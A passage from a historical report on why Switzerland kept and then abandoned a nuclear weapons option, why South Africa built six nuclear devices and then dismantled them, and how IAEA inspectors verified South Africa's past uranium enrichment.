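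The uranium estimate of 720 million francs looks too low. At the exchange rate of the time, it was about $165 million, roughly what the CIA thought in 1963 that a minimal plutonium program would cost just to reach its first test. The Swiss estimate was supposed to cover 35 years, and it relied on centrifuges that the general staff still needed money to investigate. By 1968 the general staff's own planners were assuming 1.5 to 2.6 billion francs over 15 years.

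### The Mirage affair

In 1961 the Federal Council asked parliament for 871 million francs to buy 100 Mirage fighters, the aircraft Primault had wanted for carrying atomic bombs to Moscow. On 24 April 1964 it asked for about 570 million more. The same day, the chief of the general staff applied for 20 million francs over three years to look for uranium in Switzerland, continue work on centrifuges and study weapon design and testing.

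The request for nuclear work came at a very bad time. Parliament set up the modern Swiss state's first investigating commission, which concluded that the government had misled lawmakers. Parliament cut the aircraft order to 57, and both the chief of the general staff and the air force commander left their posts. On 5 June 1964 the Federal Council reduced the requested nuclear work to employing one specialist.

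Stussi-Lauterburg regards this as the turning point, and the sequence of events supports him. The bomb had depended on the Mirage because the aircraft was to carry it and because parliament would have had to trust the same ministry with another large and uncertain budget. Secrecy made it harder for parliament to trust the ministry. Paul Schmid, one of the planners, complained in 1964 that constantly lying about his work went against his character. Annasohn agreed that the army should tell the public about the work, but the government did not take up the idea.

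Money remained short after the scandal. The planners wanted a working group that would grow from 15 to 52 full-time members, but Nello Celio, who became defence minister in 1967, allowed them two or three people. He moved to the finance ministry in July 1968. In 1969, finance ministry officials cut 1.5 million francs for centrifuge development from the 1970 budget.

### Lucens, foreign fuel and the NPT

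In January 1969 the core of an experimental reactor at Lucens, in western Switzerland, partly melted. The accident explains little about why Switzerland never built a bomb, though the BMK says it put a provisional end to Swiss hopes of one. The government had cut the military work nearly five years earlier, and the planners preferred enriched uranium to plutonium from a reactor. When Diorit, a heavy-water research reactor at Würenlingen, later closed, the chief of the general staff called the loss militarily harmless. The Lucens accident did hurt the attempt to develop a Swiss reactor design, and with it any hope of an independent supply of plutonium.

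Switzerland had no domestic source of uranium and had to rely on foreign suppliers. Its uranium reserve was Belgian. A research reactor at the University of Basel ran on American HEU from 1961, according to the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). The country's first nuclear power station started up in 1969 and used an American design that needed enriched fuel. The NPT forbids its members to sell nuclear material to non-nuclear states without safeguards, so a Swiss bomb would have put the growing nuclear power industry at risk. However, Stussi-Lauterburg does not list fuel among the causes in his summary, and it may have mattered more as a reason to join the treaty than to stop the military work.

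Switzerland signed the NPT on 27 November 1969. West Germany, whose possible bomb had been a main reason Switzerland kept considering its own, signed the next day. The Swiss parliament did not approve the treaty until December 1976, and Switzerland ratified it on 9 March 1977.

Swiss voters rejected a ban on the bomb and then a proposal to put the decision to a popular vote, yet Switzerland still did not build one. The votes allowed the general staff to continue, but it also needed ministers to request money and parliament to grant it over many years. Swedish governments had public support when they let their nuclear option lapse, whereas Swiss voters had left theirs open. A scandal over aircraft did more to close the Swiss option than the campaign against the bomb. A failed ban is therefore weak evidence that a state will build what the ban would have prohibited.

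### A committee for the day the treaty failed

Seven months before Switzerland signed the NPT, the defence ministry created a Working Committee for Nuclear Issues, known by its German initials, AAA. Its job was to preserve enough knowledge for the government to reconsider if the world changed completely, for example if the treaty collapsed and Germany armed itself. The committee met 27 times between 1969 and the end of 1988, about once every nine months. From 1970 to 1972 its work cost 67,949 francs, including pay for two physicists.

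This was nuclear hedging by a state that had promised not to build the bomb. An internal policy paper written after ratification concluded that Switzerland should use every measure the NPT allowed to remain a "nuclear threshold power", meaning a country able to build a weapon if it chose to. The treaty prohibits making or acquiring nuclear weapons and seeking help to make them, but it does not prohibit a committee from studying how its country might do so if the treaty failed. In 1979 the chief of the general staff ordered the AAA to keep a technical study of the subject up to date.

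An episode in 1985 came closer to the NPT's limits. The West German military attaché, who already knew the titles and authors of the Swiss studies, asked for some of them. The committee's technical secretary wanted to give him part of the material in exchange for something else. It is unclear from the files whether he did. Stussi-Lauterburg is sure that an exchange would not have broken the treaty, but it would have broken the government's own rule against foreign contacts, which the people involved had apparently forgotten.

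The AAA, Switzerland's nuclear committee, had also forgotten the five and a half tonnes of uranium stored in Wimmis, and it discussed several times how the country might buy and store natural uranium. In August 1981 the government decided to put the Wimmis stock under international control. IAEA safeguards had been in force in Switzerland since 1978, so the stock had apparently been outside them for about three years. It was too small to matter much militarily, but inspectors who relied on the state's declarations could not have learned of uranium that the committee itself had overlooked.

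Meanwhile the committee was losing its purpose. The defence ministry's procurement officials, whose posts parliament had demanded after the Mirage affair, steered its discussions away from triggers and other weapon parts. The committee spent its time on other projects, such as protecting equipment from the electromagnetic pulse of a nuclear explosion. On the last day of 1985 its chairman, Gérard de Loës, asked the defence minister to have the government confirm that Switzerland still wanted to be a threshold country, but he got a reserved response. The committee eventually voted to dissolve itself, with one abstention, and the defence minister, Arnold Koller, agreed on 1 November 1988.

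### Dating the end

Switzerland's nuclear weapons program has several possible end dates. The Federal Council stopped expanding the work in 1964, but officers were still estimating the cost of 400 warheads in 1968, so the aim had survived. After Switzerland signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in November 1969, the AAA worked to preserve the ability to build weapons rather than to obtain them. The best date for the end of the program is therefore 1969, and hedging ended in 1988. Switzerland never had a program by the narrow test that Jonter applied to Sweden, which requires a government decision to build weapons.

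Outsiders would have found these dates hard to establish at the time. The United States did hear about the 1963 production study while the Swiss were still writing it, and Stussi-Lauterburg thinks the news probably strengthened American efforts to negotiate the NPT. After 1978 inspectors could count nuclear material, but the AAA produced only documents, which those counts would not detect.

### The last plutonium and the next vote

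Switzerland did own about 20 kg of plutonium, separated from Diorit's spent fuel and stored at Würenlingen since the 1960s, according to a government statement quoted in the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United States brings plutonium from Germany, Switzerland, and Japan* (2016). This was two and a half significant quantities, and nearly thirty times as much as Swedish weapons researchers ever handled.

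American and Swiss officials said that the plutonium was for developing new reactor fuel. This is plausible, since the military planners had found the plutonium route almost three times as expensive as uranium. But civilian and military work were hard to separate at Diorit too. Stussi-Lauterburg suggests that one original purpose of the reactor was to train specialists who would be useful for weapons. The plutonium left for the United States in early 2016, and NNSA's *United States Collaborates with Switzerland to Remove Last Remaining Separated Plutonium* announced that Switzerland had no separated plutonium left. In August 2026 the American contractor reported that it had finished mixing the plutonium with a substance that makes it difficult to recover. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Savannah River Site completes "downblending" of Swiss plutonium* (2026) notes that this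 does not change the plutonium's isotopes.

Switzerland is still neutral and still a party to the NPT, and it has applied the Additional Protocol since 2005. On 27 September 2026, 70.15% of voters rejected a stricter definition of neutrality that would have barred cooperation with military alliances unless an attack on Switzerland was under way or in preparation (Xinhua, *Les Suisses rejettent une initiative pour une définition constitutionnelle plus stricte*, 2026).

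Switzerland is due to vote again on nuclear weapons, after campaigners submitted 105,674 valid signatures in December 2025 for an initiative that would oblige it to join the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The treaty, in force since 2021, is a complete ban that no nuclear-armed state has accepted. The government recommended rejection in April 2026. The foreign ministry's *Nuclear Weapons Ban Initiative* (2026) argues that joining would be purely symbolic and would make cooperation with Western partners harder. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *Switzerland* finds that the country already complies with every prohibition in the treaty. The government also objects that a constitutional commitment would reduce its flexibility. Ministers in 1961 had wanted to keep the question open too, though they had a Swiss bomb in mind rather than relations with allies of the United States.

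## Why South Africa built six nuclear weapons and destroyed them

Unlike Sweden and Switzerland, which stopped before they had built a nuclear device, South Africa had six complete devices and parts of a seventh by 1989. The white minority government that enforced apartheid secretly dismantled them over the next two years and admitted to them only in 1993. It also destroyed many of the papers that would explain its decisions, so historians still disagree about its motives.

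### From mining explosives to a bomb

South Africa mined a great deal of uranium and could earn more by selling it enriched. In 1970 Prime Minister John Vorster told parliament that South African scientists had developed their own enrichment process. The government then built a pilot plant, the Y Plant, at Valindaba near Pretoria. Stumpf (1995), who headed the state's Atomic Energy Corporation, dates the plant's first highly enriched uranium (HEU) to January 1978. In August 1979 the uranium gas reacted with the hydrogen that carried it through the plant. The accident stopped production, and the plant made no more HEU until July 1981.

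South Africa began work on a nuclear explosive before it had any material to put in it. In 1971 the minister of mines approved research into nuclear explosions for civil uses such as excavation, which the United States had also been studying. In 1974 Vorster approved the development of a device and a test site. A small team at an ammunition factory near Cape Town worked on a gun-type design, like that of the Hiroshima bomb, in which a propellant fires one piece of HEU down a barrel into another. Neither piece can sustain an explosive chain reaction alone, but together they can. A gun-type weapon needs much more uranium than an implosion weapon, which uses explosives to squeeze the material, but it is so simple that its builders can trust it without a nuclear test.

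The people involved disagree about when this became a nuclear weapons program. In *Speech by South African President F.W. De Klerk to a Joint Session* (1993), De Klerk dated the decision to build a deterrent to 1974. Stumpf dates the change of purpose to 1977. *South Africa’s Nuclear Weapons Program* (Barletta and Ellington, 1999) gives two more possible dates, 1973 from an American intelligence report and October 1978 from officials of Armscor, the state arms company.

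The explanation depends partly on when South Africa decided to build the bomb. Cuban troops joined the war in Angola in 1975, and the United States cut off fuel for a South African research reactor in 1976. These events could have caused a decision in 1977 or 1978, but not one that Vorster took in 1974. The later date fits Stumpf's argument that American pressure pushed South Africa towards the bomb.

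At least some officers wanted nuclear weapons well before 1977. *Israel and the South African Bomb* (Liberman, 2004) analyses a defence force paper from 1975, since released, that recommended acquiring nuclear-armed Jericho missiles from Israel. But the engineers' first device was too big and heavy for an aircraft or missile to deliver, so the talk of using nuclear explosives for mining may have been sincere for a while.

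By 1977 South Africa had two shafts, each about 200 metres deep, at Vastrap in the Kalahari Desert. The scientists planned to hold a rehearsal there in August with depleted uranium in place of HEU (a "cold test") and to set off a real explosion the following year. A Soviet satellite photographed the site on 30 July, and the Soviet Union told the United States. Vorster had the site abandoned under heavy diplomatic pressure. The scientists' poor security had embarrassed the government, which gave the job of building weapons to Armscor in 1979.

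### Five weapons and a test device

Armscor opened a dedicated factory called Circle in 1981, hidden inside a vehicle-testing centre near Pretoria. The usual count of six weapons includes a device that was suitable only for an underground test. Scientists had built it in 1978 and fitted it with highly enriched uranium in November 1979. Kelley (2020), in *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme*, therefore counts five weapons. He was an American weapons engineer and the only member of the IAEA's 1993 team whose security clearance allowed him to examine the designs.

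Each device used about 55 kg of highly enriched uranium, roughly twice the IAEA's "significant quantity." Foreign Affairs' *Why South Africa Gave Up the Bomb* (1993) gives a yield of 10 to 18 kilotons, close to that of the Hiroshima bomb. Officials kept the nuclear and non-nuclear parts in separate vaults. Assembling a weapon required four codes, one known only to the head of government.

According to the official history, Armscor produced devices steadily from 1982, at less than one a year. Kelley disputes this. He writes that a dummy test in about 1982 exposed a serious safety fault, and that the engineers delivered no usable weapon until 1988 and finished most of them in 1988 and 1989. Barletta and Ellington date the first fully approved model, which a Buccaneer bomber could carry, to August 1987. If either date is right, South Africa had no dependable bomb for most of its war in Angola.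 The government tolerated the delay for years, which suggests it was not counting on the weapons to win the war.

The program was cheap for a project of its kind. Stumpf put the total at less than 680 million rand over ten years, about $200 million at the 1995 exchange rate, and about 400 people worked on it at any one time. The African National Congress (ANC), the liberation movement that the government had banned in 1960, doubted such figures, pointing out that the atomic energy budget had reached 980 million rand in a single year.

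### A strategy aimed at Washington

In 1978 the government adopted a three-stage strategy. First, it would neither confirm nor deny having the bomb. If foreign forces threatened South African territory, it would tell the United States or other powers in confidence. If they did not intervene, it would announce the weapons publicly or explode one underground. The government never went beyond the first stage.

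The purpose, in de Klerk's words, was "to persuade them to intervene". South Africa's deterrent was meant to frighten the United States into rescuing a government it had stopped helping, whereas a nuclear deterrent is normally meant to frighten an enemy. In 1976 the US Congress had ended American involvement in Angola, including the CIA's covert support for South African forces there. South African leaders concluded that nobody would help them unless a regional war threatened to become nuclear.

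Former leaders insist that they never meant to use the weapons in battle. They have an obvious interest in saying so, and the hardware is mixed evidence. Armscor designed the weapons to fit a glide bomb or a missile, which an underground test would not require. But according to Kelley, nobody specified the weapons' yield, which an officer planning a nuclear strike would need to know. The defence force also seems to have taken little part in the program. In 1988 Armscor renovated one of the Kalahari test shafts, although Soviet and American satellites were watching the site. The renovation fits the three-stage strategy better than any plan to use the weapons in battle.

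The strategy had critics inside the government. Van Wyk and Möser (2019), in *1989 in South(ern) Africa*, describe an unsigned paper from September 1988 that set out the foreign ministry's view. The ministry argued that the bomb had deterred neither ANC attacks nor foreign sanctions, and that it had hardly any targets in "the sparsely populated openness of Africa". It also thought that foreign powers might take pre-emptive action if South Africa's bomb were confirmed. This was the most damaging objection, because the plan depended on Washington responding to South Africa's nuclear blackmail by protecting it.

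### The threat from Angola

The forces South Africa feared were conventional. After a coup in Lisbon in 1974, Portugal withdrew from Angola and Mozambique, which had shielded South Africa to the north and east. Soviet-backed Cuban troops, who eventually numbered 50,000, then fought beside Angola's new government. Most of the fighting took place in Angola and along its border with South West Africa (now Namibia), which South Africa controlled.

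No neighbour of South Africa had nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union did, and Magnus Malan, a former defence minister, later said that only the international community had prevented the Russians from using one in Angola. But South Africa's Buccaneer bombers could not have reached the Soviet Union, so South Africa could not have deterred a Soviet nuclear attack by threatening to retaliate. The bombs were also useless against the ANC, which drew its support from South Africa's own population.

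Liberman (2001), in *The Rise and Fall of the South African Bomb*, drew on dozens of interviews with nuclear policymakers. He found that the threat to South Africa was remote and that nuclear weapons could do little about it, so security concerns only weakly predict the country's decision to build them. "They did it because they could," a South African colleague of Kelley's said.

### From the Angola accords to disclosure

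| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 1985 | President P.W. Botha limits the program to seven gun-type devices |
| July 1988 | South Africa asks for talks on joining the NPT |
| 22 December 1988 | South Africa, Angola and Cuba sign accords on Namibian independence and the withdrawal of Cuban troops |
| September 1989 | F.W. de Klerk becomes president and orders a review of the program |
| November 1989 | De Klerk approves dismantlement in principle |
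| February 1990 | The government legalises the ANC and frees Nelson Mandela; on the 26th de Klerk signs the order to dismantle |
| July 1990 | Work on the first device begins |
| 10 July 1991 | South Africa joins the NPT |
| 24 March 1993 | De Klerk tells parliament that the weapons had existed |

De Klerk had technicians dismantle one complete device at a time, so South Africa kept a shrinking arsenal until the last one. Destroying half of every device first would have disarmed the country more quickly. An independent auditor, the retired physicist Wynand Mouton, tracked the uranium as Armscor removed it, recast it and returned it to the Atomic Energy Corporation. The last of it arrived on the night of 5 September 1991, eight weeks after South Africa had joined the NPT.

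According to the official account, the weapons were gone by then. Kelley writes that Armscor kept them intact, without their uranium, until 1993 in case the government changed its mind. He saw what was left of them that year, though he published his account 27 years later and relied partly on memory. If he is right, South Africa kept a nuclear hedge while it belonged to the treaty. It also still had the HEU metal, which it could have recast into weapon parts within days or weeks. But inspectors were counting the metal from late 1991, so the government could not easily have taken it back unnoticed.

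South Africa was slow to join the NPT after the order to dismantle its weapons. Van Wyk and Möser think de Klerk feared that right-wing whites would call joining a sell-out, and that he wanted to trade membership for readmission to international nuclear bodies. According to MacKinnon's (2025) review, *Robin E. Möser. Disarming Apartheid*, Möser's later book adds that the government wanted neighbouring states to join first. The United States and the Soviet Union pressed those neighbours to join. This was the closest South Africa came to bargaining with its opponents over the bomb, and those opponents had no nuclear weapons to give up.

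The government kept the past program secret even after joining the NPT, which requires members to declare their current nuclear material but not their former weapons. Foreign Affairs reports that the officials who reviewed the program in 1989 advised secrecy because of the coming political transition and the harsh treatment of Iraq. The concern about Iraq must have arisen later, since UN inspectors did not begin work there until 1991. By 1993 the ANC and the American government suspected that South Africa was hiding something. The day after de Klerk's speech, the CIA's *South Africa* (1993) described the speech as an attempt to end that scrutiny.

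### The motives and the dates

The threat to South Africa receded early enough to explain the decision. Cuba agreed to leave Angola nine months before de Klerk ordered his review. The Soviet collapse, which some accounts list among the causes, came later. De Klerk ordered the review two months before the Berlin Wall fell, and by the time the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, the weapons' uranium was already back in storage.

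A safer border can explain why the weapons no longer seemed necessary, but not why the government destroyed them instead of storing them. P.W. Botha stayed in office for about eight months after the accords without ordering dismantlement, although a stroke in January 1989 had weakened him. In the late 1980s Armscor expected the seven devices to wear out by 2000 and was planning upgraded replacements. In 1985 Armscor had obtained money to develop an implosion weapon, and it built a new laboratory for the work, so it is doubtful that the limit Botha set that year was the first sign of a reversal, as Stumpf suggests.

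South Africa's isolation helps explain why storing the weapons was not enough. The country had faced a mandatory UN arms embargo since 1977 and broad American sanctions since 1986. For years this pressure did not produce disarmament, and Stumpf argues that it had the opposite effect, because Washington had little left to threaten once it had cut off reactor fuel. The government also saw no point in joining the NPT while apartheid kept other sanctions in place. That changed when de Klerk decided to end apartheid. In September 1989 he told his senior advisers that South Africa could escape its isolation only by dismantling both apartheid and the nuclear weapons program. The United States lifted its nuclear sanctions after South Africa joined the treaty.

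The most disputed motive is the outgoing government's wish to keep the ANC from inheriting the bomb. Niel Barnard, the head of the intelligence service, later called this an important reason for dismantling the arsenal, and said he had worried about Mandela's closeness to the Libyan leader Muammar Gaddafi. In November 1989, after a lunch with the Atomic Energy Corporation, a foreign ministry official recorded that the corporation wanted South Africa to join the NPT quickly in case the ANC took power. The timing also looks suggestive, since de Klerk gave his order in the month of Mandela's release.

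De Klerk never gave this as a reason. MacKinnon reports that Möser found no evidence for it in the archives or in his interviews. This must mean evidence about the decision itself, since the earlier article by van Wyk and Möser includes both Barnard's statement and the note of the lunch. Stumpf denies that de Klerk feared irresponsible behaviour by the ANC. But he also says that handing over power was complicated enough without having to hand over bombs, which is still a reason to get rid of them before the transition.

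*The African National Congress and Apartheid South Africa’s Nuclear Weapons Program* (van Wyk and van Wyk, 2020) traces the ANC's opposition to nuclear weapons back to the 1950s, but officials could have feared an ANC bomb even if the ANC did not want one. Their handling of the uranium is better evidence of whether that fear was their main reason for disarming. *South Africa's Nuclear Free Decade* (Cirincione, 2004) estimates that the country still had about 330 kg of weapons-grade uranium and 55 kg enriched to 80%, which together match the contents of seven devices holding 55 kg each. The ANC government therefore inherited the hardest part of a bomb to make, though under IAEA inspection. If the outgoing government had mainly wanted to keep the bomb from its successors, it would probably have sold or diluted the uranium before the 1994 election. It would also have had good reason to prefer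 the faster method of dismantling.

De Klerk's personal doubts are harder to test. Long after the decision, he said that he had disliked the program since he learned of it as the minister responsible for mines and energy, and that such a bomb was meaningless in a bush war. He ordered the review within weeks of becoming president, which supports his account. But he had known about the program for years by then, and the available sources describe no objection from him before 1989.

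He also met little resistance. The armed forces had little use for the weapons, Armscor had become more interested in satellites and conventional missiles, and the Atomic Energy Corporation wanted the benefits of NPT membership. Because hardly anyone knew about the arsenal, no parliamentary faction or public movement defended it.

Liberman found some support for explanations based on security, organisational interests and international pressure, but could not decide between them because their predictions overlap. *South Africa's Nuclear Decisions* (Purkitt and Burgess, 2002) criticised him for leaving out the leaders' psychology. The dates allow a somewhat firmer conclusion, that the Angola accords removed the main argument for keeping the weapons and the plan to end apartheid made it worthwhile to give them up. Fear of an ANC bomb probably influenced some officials, but nobody has shown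 that it decided the matter for de Klerk.

### What the missing papers could have settled

The most useful evidence would be the report de Klerk approved in November 1989, along with minutes of the meetings that discussed it. If fear of the ANC was decisive, the report should tie the schedule to the expected transfer of power. The known deadline of September 1991 instead matches the 18 months engineers said they needed. Papers from Botha's last months would show whether his government was already moving towards dismantlement after the accords. If so, de Klerk's election mattered less. A record of de Klerk objecting to the program in the 1980s would support his account of his motives.

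Many such papers no longer exist. South African History Online's *The dismantlement of South Africa's nuclear weapons* (2011) estimates that the government destroyed 12,000 documents about the program. According to Barletta and Ellington, officials destroyed the last policy-making documents on 24 March 1993, the day de Klerk told parliament that "we are concealing nothing". Armscor kept each device's manufacturing records to show inspectors. Historians therefore know much more about how South Africa built its weapons than about what ministers said when they decided to give them up. De Klerk's signed order survives as the Republic of South Africa's *Dismantling of Nuclear Weapons* (1990).

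The nuclear files were destroyed as part of a much larger purge. South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which investigated apartheid-era abuses, found that the cabinet had approved destroying state records to keep them from the new democratic government (report, vol. 1, ch. 8). Researchers also struggle to see the records that survive. *Legislative Disconnect or Institutional Gatekeeping* (Kleynhans and Gordon, 2020) describes an almost total ban on access to military documents from 1970 onwards.

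Historians have had to rely on the memories of people with reputations to protect, and some of that testimony is unreliable. De Klerk told parliament that South Africa had never acquired nuclear weapons materials from another country, but Kelley's chronology includes four containers of tritium, a form of hydrogen that can increase a bomb's yield, which arrived from Israel in 1977. Gaps in the record have also allowed rumours to spread. After the 1994 election, a book claimed that South Africa had made 24 devices and moved some to Israel, and South African History Online records that Mandela had to deny that the program had continued. The ANC's papers and foreign archives may fill some gaps, but they are unlikely to record what de Klerk's ministers said to one another in November 1989.

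## How inspectors checked South Africa's past production

IAEA inspectors arrived in South Africa in November 1991 to check its declaration of nuclear material, two months after the last uranium from its weapons had gone back into storage. The declaration included several hundred kilograms of highly enriched uranium (HEU). With no bombs left to count, the inspectors had to work out whether South Africa had ever made more HEU than it declared. If the declaration left out even 55 kg, the country could have kept enough for another weapon.

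Inspectors call the two parts of this task correctness and completeness. A declaration is correct if the listed material exists in the stated form and amount, which inspectors can check by measuring it. It is complete if the state has left nothing out, which inspectors can't establish by measuring the listed material. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a set of conversations among former IAEA staff published by the American national laboratory PNNL, one participant recalls a long discussion in the office of Hans Blix, then the head of the IAEA, about whether correctness implied completeness. The group decided to treat them separately.

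In September 1991 the IAEA's member states asked it to verify that South Africa's list of nuclear material and installations was complete. Until then IAEA inspectors had regularly visited only a research reactor, a laboratory for handling radioactive material and the Koeberg power station. The inspectors then spent sixteen months reconstructing the output of South Africa's enrichment plants while the country still kept its past program secret. The Institute for Science and International Security reports that they soon suspected a weapons program. Demetrius Perricos, one of the senior inspectors, recalled in the PNNL conversations that there was too much highly enriched uranium for all of it to be fuel for the research reactor.

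### The uranium balance

An enrichment plant divides uranium into an enriched product and leftover depleted uranium, which engineers call tails. It neither creates nor destroys uranium, so the feed must equal the product plus the tails. The U-235 in the feed must likewise equal the U-235 in the product plus the U-235 in the tails. Combining the two equations gives the amount of product the plant should have made:

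product = feed × (feed assay − tails assay) ÷ (product assay − tails assay)

A small error in the tails assay, the percentage of U-235 in the depleted uranium, changes the estimate of how much HEU a plant made. Suppose a plant turns 12,000 kg of natural uranium, at 0.711% U-235, into HEU at 90%. If the tails contain 0.30%, the product is 12,000 × 0.411 ÷ 89.70, or about 55 kg, enough for one South African weapon. If they really contain 0.31%, the product is about 53.7 kg, which is 1.3 kg or 2.4% less. For a stock of 400 kg, roughly what South Africa had enriched to 80% or more, the same error comes to nearly 10 kg, about a third of a significant quantity.

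The operators of the Y Plant, where South Africa made its HEU, knew their tails much less precisely than this. They had measured the valuable HEU with care, but Stumpf explains that they had neither mixed the contents of the tails cylinders nor analysed them accurately. Cochran (1994), in *Highly Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons*, adds that they had filled the cylinders in layers, and that the assay had varied between 0.2% and 0.6% over the plant's life. A sample from one layer therefore revealed little about the rest of the cylinder. The operators put the average at 0.456%, with a standard deviation of 0.071 percentage points, seven times the error in the example above. Applied to the same 12,000 kg of feed, their uncertainty has a large effect:

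| Average tails assay | HEU (90%) from 12,000 kg of natural uranium |
|---|---|
| 0.385% (one standard deviation lower) | 43.7 kg |
| 0.456% (operators' estimate) | 34.2 kg |
| 0.527% (one standard deviation higher) | 24.7 kg |

The plant had produced about 370 tonnes of tails, which held some 1,700 kg of U-235, far more than the HEU did. South Africa's Atomic Energy Corporation calculated that the balance could be wrong by 526 kg of U-235, or 21 significant quantities, in either direction at two standard deviations.

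The inspectors' calculations showed less U-235 than there should have been. The corporation said publicly that its margin of error was more than five times this "actual discrepancy", from which Cochran inferred that the accounts were short by 88 to 105 kg of U-235, enough for about two more weapons. But if the tails had actually averaged about 0.48% instead of 0.456%, all the missing U-235 would have been in the cylinders, and an error of that size was well within the operators' margin. Cochran pointed out that better measurements could also have made the gap larger.

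### Fifteen years of plant records

The balance was too uncertain to show whether South Africa was hiding anything, so the inspectors needed other evidence of how the plant had operated. According to the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992), South Africa first offered only the Y Plant's operating records. The team considered these insufficient and obtained the plant's accounts, figures for its electricity consumption since 1980, the records of a second enrichment plant and a history of uranium imports. Safeguards agreements require a state to keep such records for only five years, but many of these went back to the mid-1970s.

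There were too many records to read in full at first, so the inspectors checked a random selection for consistency and looked closely at periods when production had risen or fallen. By September 1992 they had found that the records agreed with one another and with the declared output, but they still could not close the U-235 balance. The plant's managers had been reluctant to interrupt production for stocktaking, and they had lacked instruments to measure the uranium inside the equipment.

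Over the following year, the team substantially reduced the discrepancy by going back through the records, especially those of HEU recovered after the Y Plant closed. Three of the IAEA officials involved describe the work in *Nuclear verification in South Africa* (Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, 1995).

The inspectors also estimated how much HEU the plant could have made. They went through thousands of records of its daily condition, including which separation units were working, how much uranium went in and what came out. They had to allow for breakdowns and uranium lost in chemical reactions inside the plant. One inspector remembered in the PNNL conversations that they did the calculations for all fifteen years with hand calculators. The results matched the amount of HEU South Africa had declared.

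This second estimate did not depend on the average tails assay the way the balance did, but it came from the same plant's paperwork, which South Africa could have forged. The IAEA therefore took small samples of the records and had the FBI and agencies in other countries date the ink and paper. All of them confirmed the dates. The inspector who worked on the records had never doubted them, because he came to recognise the habits of individual operators. To hide a weapon's worth of HEU in the records, a forger would have had to change the daily logs, the accounts and the electricity figures so that they all still agreed.

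The second plant, which made low-enriched uranium for Koeberg, also had a discrepancy. Baeckmann and colleagues report that, for one period, the operating records showed much more U-235 going into the tails store than the accounts did. The inspectors analysed samples of the stored tails and found that the operating records were right. The accountants had entered incorrect standard values instead of measured ones, and correcting this error removed most of the discrepancy.

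### A shed in the Kalahari

The 1992 investigation was much less successful at finding traces of the weapons program itself. Acting on information from member states, the inspectors asked to see Vastrap, the abandoned test site in the Kalahari. According to the IAEA, they saw a corrugated-metal building about twenty metres wide, with a concrete floor and a large concrete ramp. Their hosts said the air force used it for storage and as a workshop. The inspectors took environmental samples and reported no evidence of a nuclear test there.

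This was true, since South Africa had never carried out a nuclear test at Vastrap. But Stumpf says South Africa put up a corrugated-iron shed over one of the two test shafts in the late 1980s, and the building the inspectors visited was almost certainly that shed.

They also visited Building 5000, a disused building at the Pelindaba nuclear centre near Pretoria. Officials said a reactor development group had used it. Cochran thinks South Africa probably did its early weapons work there. According to Baeckmann and colleagues, South African officials readily gave access to both places but claimed not to know exactly what had gone on there.

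The weapons factory was not on the list of nuclear facilities, and it contained no nuclear material by the time safeguards began. According to an account quoted by the Nuclear Weapon Archive, Armscor workers removed walls and broke up the concrete floor until the radioactivity fell to background levels, so that Armscor could plausibly deny the program had existed.

### The weapons sites in 1993

On the day de Klerk told parliament about the weapons, two inspectors were at Pelindaba, still working on the discrepancies. They visited the main weapons facilities the next day, and a larger team made three visits between April and August 1993. The team interviewed the program's leading staff and toured the former factory, the storage vaults and several explosives test sites.

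The inspectors' most important check was on the HEU. The Atomic Energy Corporation had supplied it to Armscor, and each had its own records of what was sent and returned. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) reports that the team compared the two sets of records and concluded that all the HEU had been returned before safeguards began. Nobody had kept such records for the natural and depleted uranium used in experimental devices. Officials said they had thought of it as ordinary metal.

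The inspectors also tried to account for the other parts of the weapons. Armscor had kept log books of the numbered components in each device. It had also kept some damaged parts and handwritten lists from the dismantling. The numbers on the surviving parts matched the logs. There were no dismantling records for the test device.

South Africa restricted who could see the design papers, many of which were in Afrikaans. Perricos recalled in the PNNL conversations that he took a Norwegian colleague who had lived in a Dutch-speaking part of Belgium and could follow the Afrikaans. They spent about four days in a vault comparing documents.

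The IAEA and South Africa agreed to treat the shafts at Vastrap as useless once restoring them would be harder or more expensive than digging new ones. In July 1993, workers filled the shafts with sand and cast reinforced concrete plugs at several depths while inspectors watched.

The records that proved what had gone into each weapon could also have helped someone build another. The IAEA recommended keeping the archive for three months in case of further questions and then destroying it. Perricos described burning large truckloads of records in the desert.

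The IAEA was supposed to keep its own record of the work, but Kelley (2023) writes in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* that the agency lost its day-to-day files on South Africa in the late 1990s. The files that turned up in 2008 were shredded. Burning the designs was a reasonable precaution, but without the inspectors' notes, nobody can check how the inspectors reached their conclusions. Kelley's first lesson for future inspections is not to destroy evidence before anyone has analysed it thoroughly.

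### What "no evidence" asserts

In September 1992 the IAEA said it had found "no evidence" that the declared inventory was incomplete. A year later it went further, saying it was "reasonable to conclude" that the amount of HEU the Y Plant could have produced was consistent with the declaration. It also found "no indication" that any sensitive weapon components remained usable.

These statements mean that the inspectors had examined certain places, records and materials and found nothing that contradicted South Africa's account. South Africa could still have hidden something, and the statements include no estimate of how likely that was. Baeckmann and colleagues acknowledged that some uncertainty remained, as it does whenever a large nuclear program comes under safeguards for the first time.

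Such a finding is more reassuring if the search was likely to uncover a deception. The 1992 visit to Vastrap provided little reassurance, because inspectors could stand in the shed without learning what it covered. The finding on HEU deserves more confidence, because the transfer records, the dating of the documents and two calculations all supported it, and a secret stock would have required false entries in many places.

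Outsiders still cannot tell how large a secret stock the investigation could have missed. South Africa kept the quantity of its HEU secret, and the IAEA did not report how much of the U-235 discrepancy remained. A result "consistent" with the declaration could therefore differ from it by a few kilograms or by more than a significant quantity.

The IAEA took much longer to reach its broadest conclusion, that all of South Africa's nuclear material remained in peaceful use. South Africa adopted the Additional Protocol in 2002, but according to the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, the IAEA first reached this conclusion in its statement for 2010. Some HEU was still mixed into contaminated filters and other waste, stored in thousands of drums. Kelley says that analysing some of this waste took until 2012, but he describes it as an accounting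 problem, not a sign that the weapons program might return.

### Why cooperation mattered more than instruments

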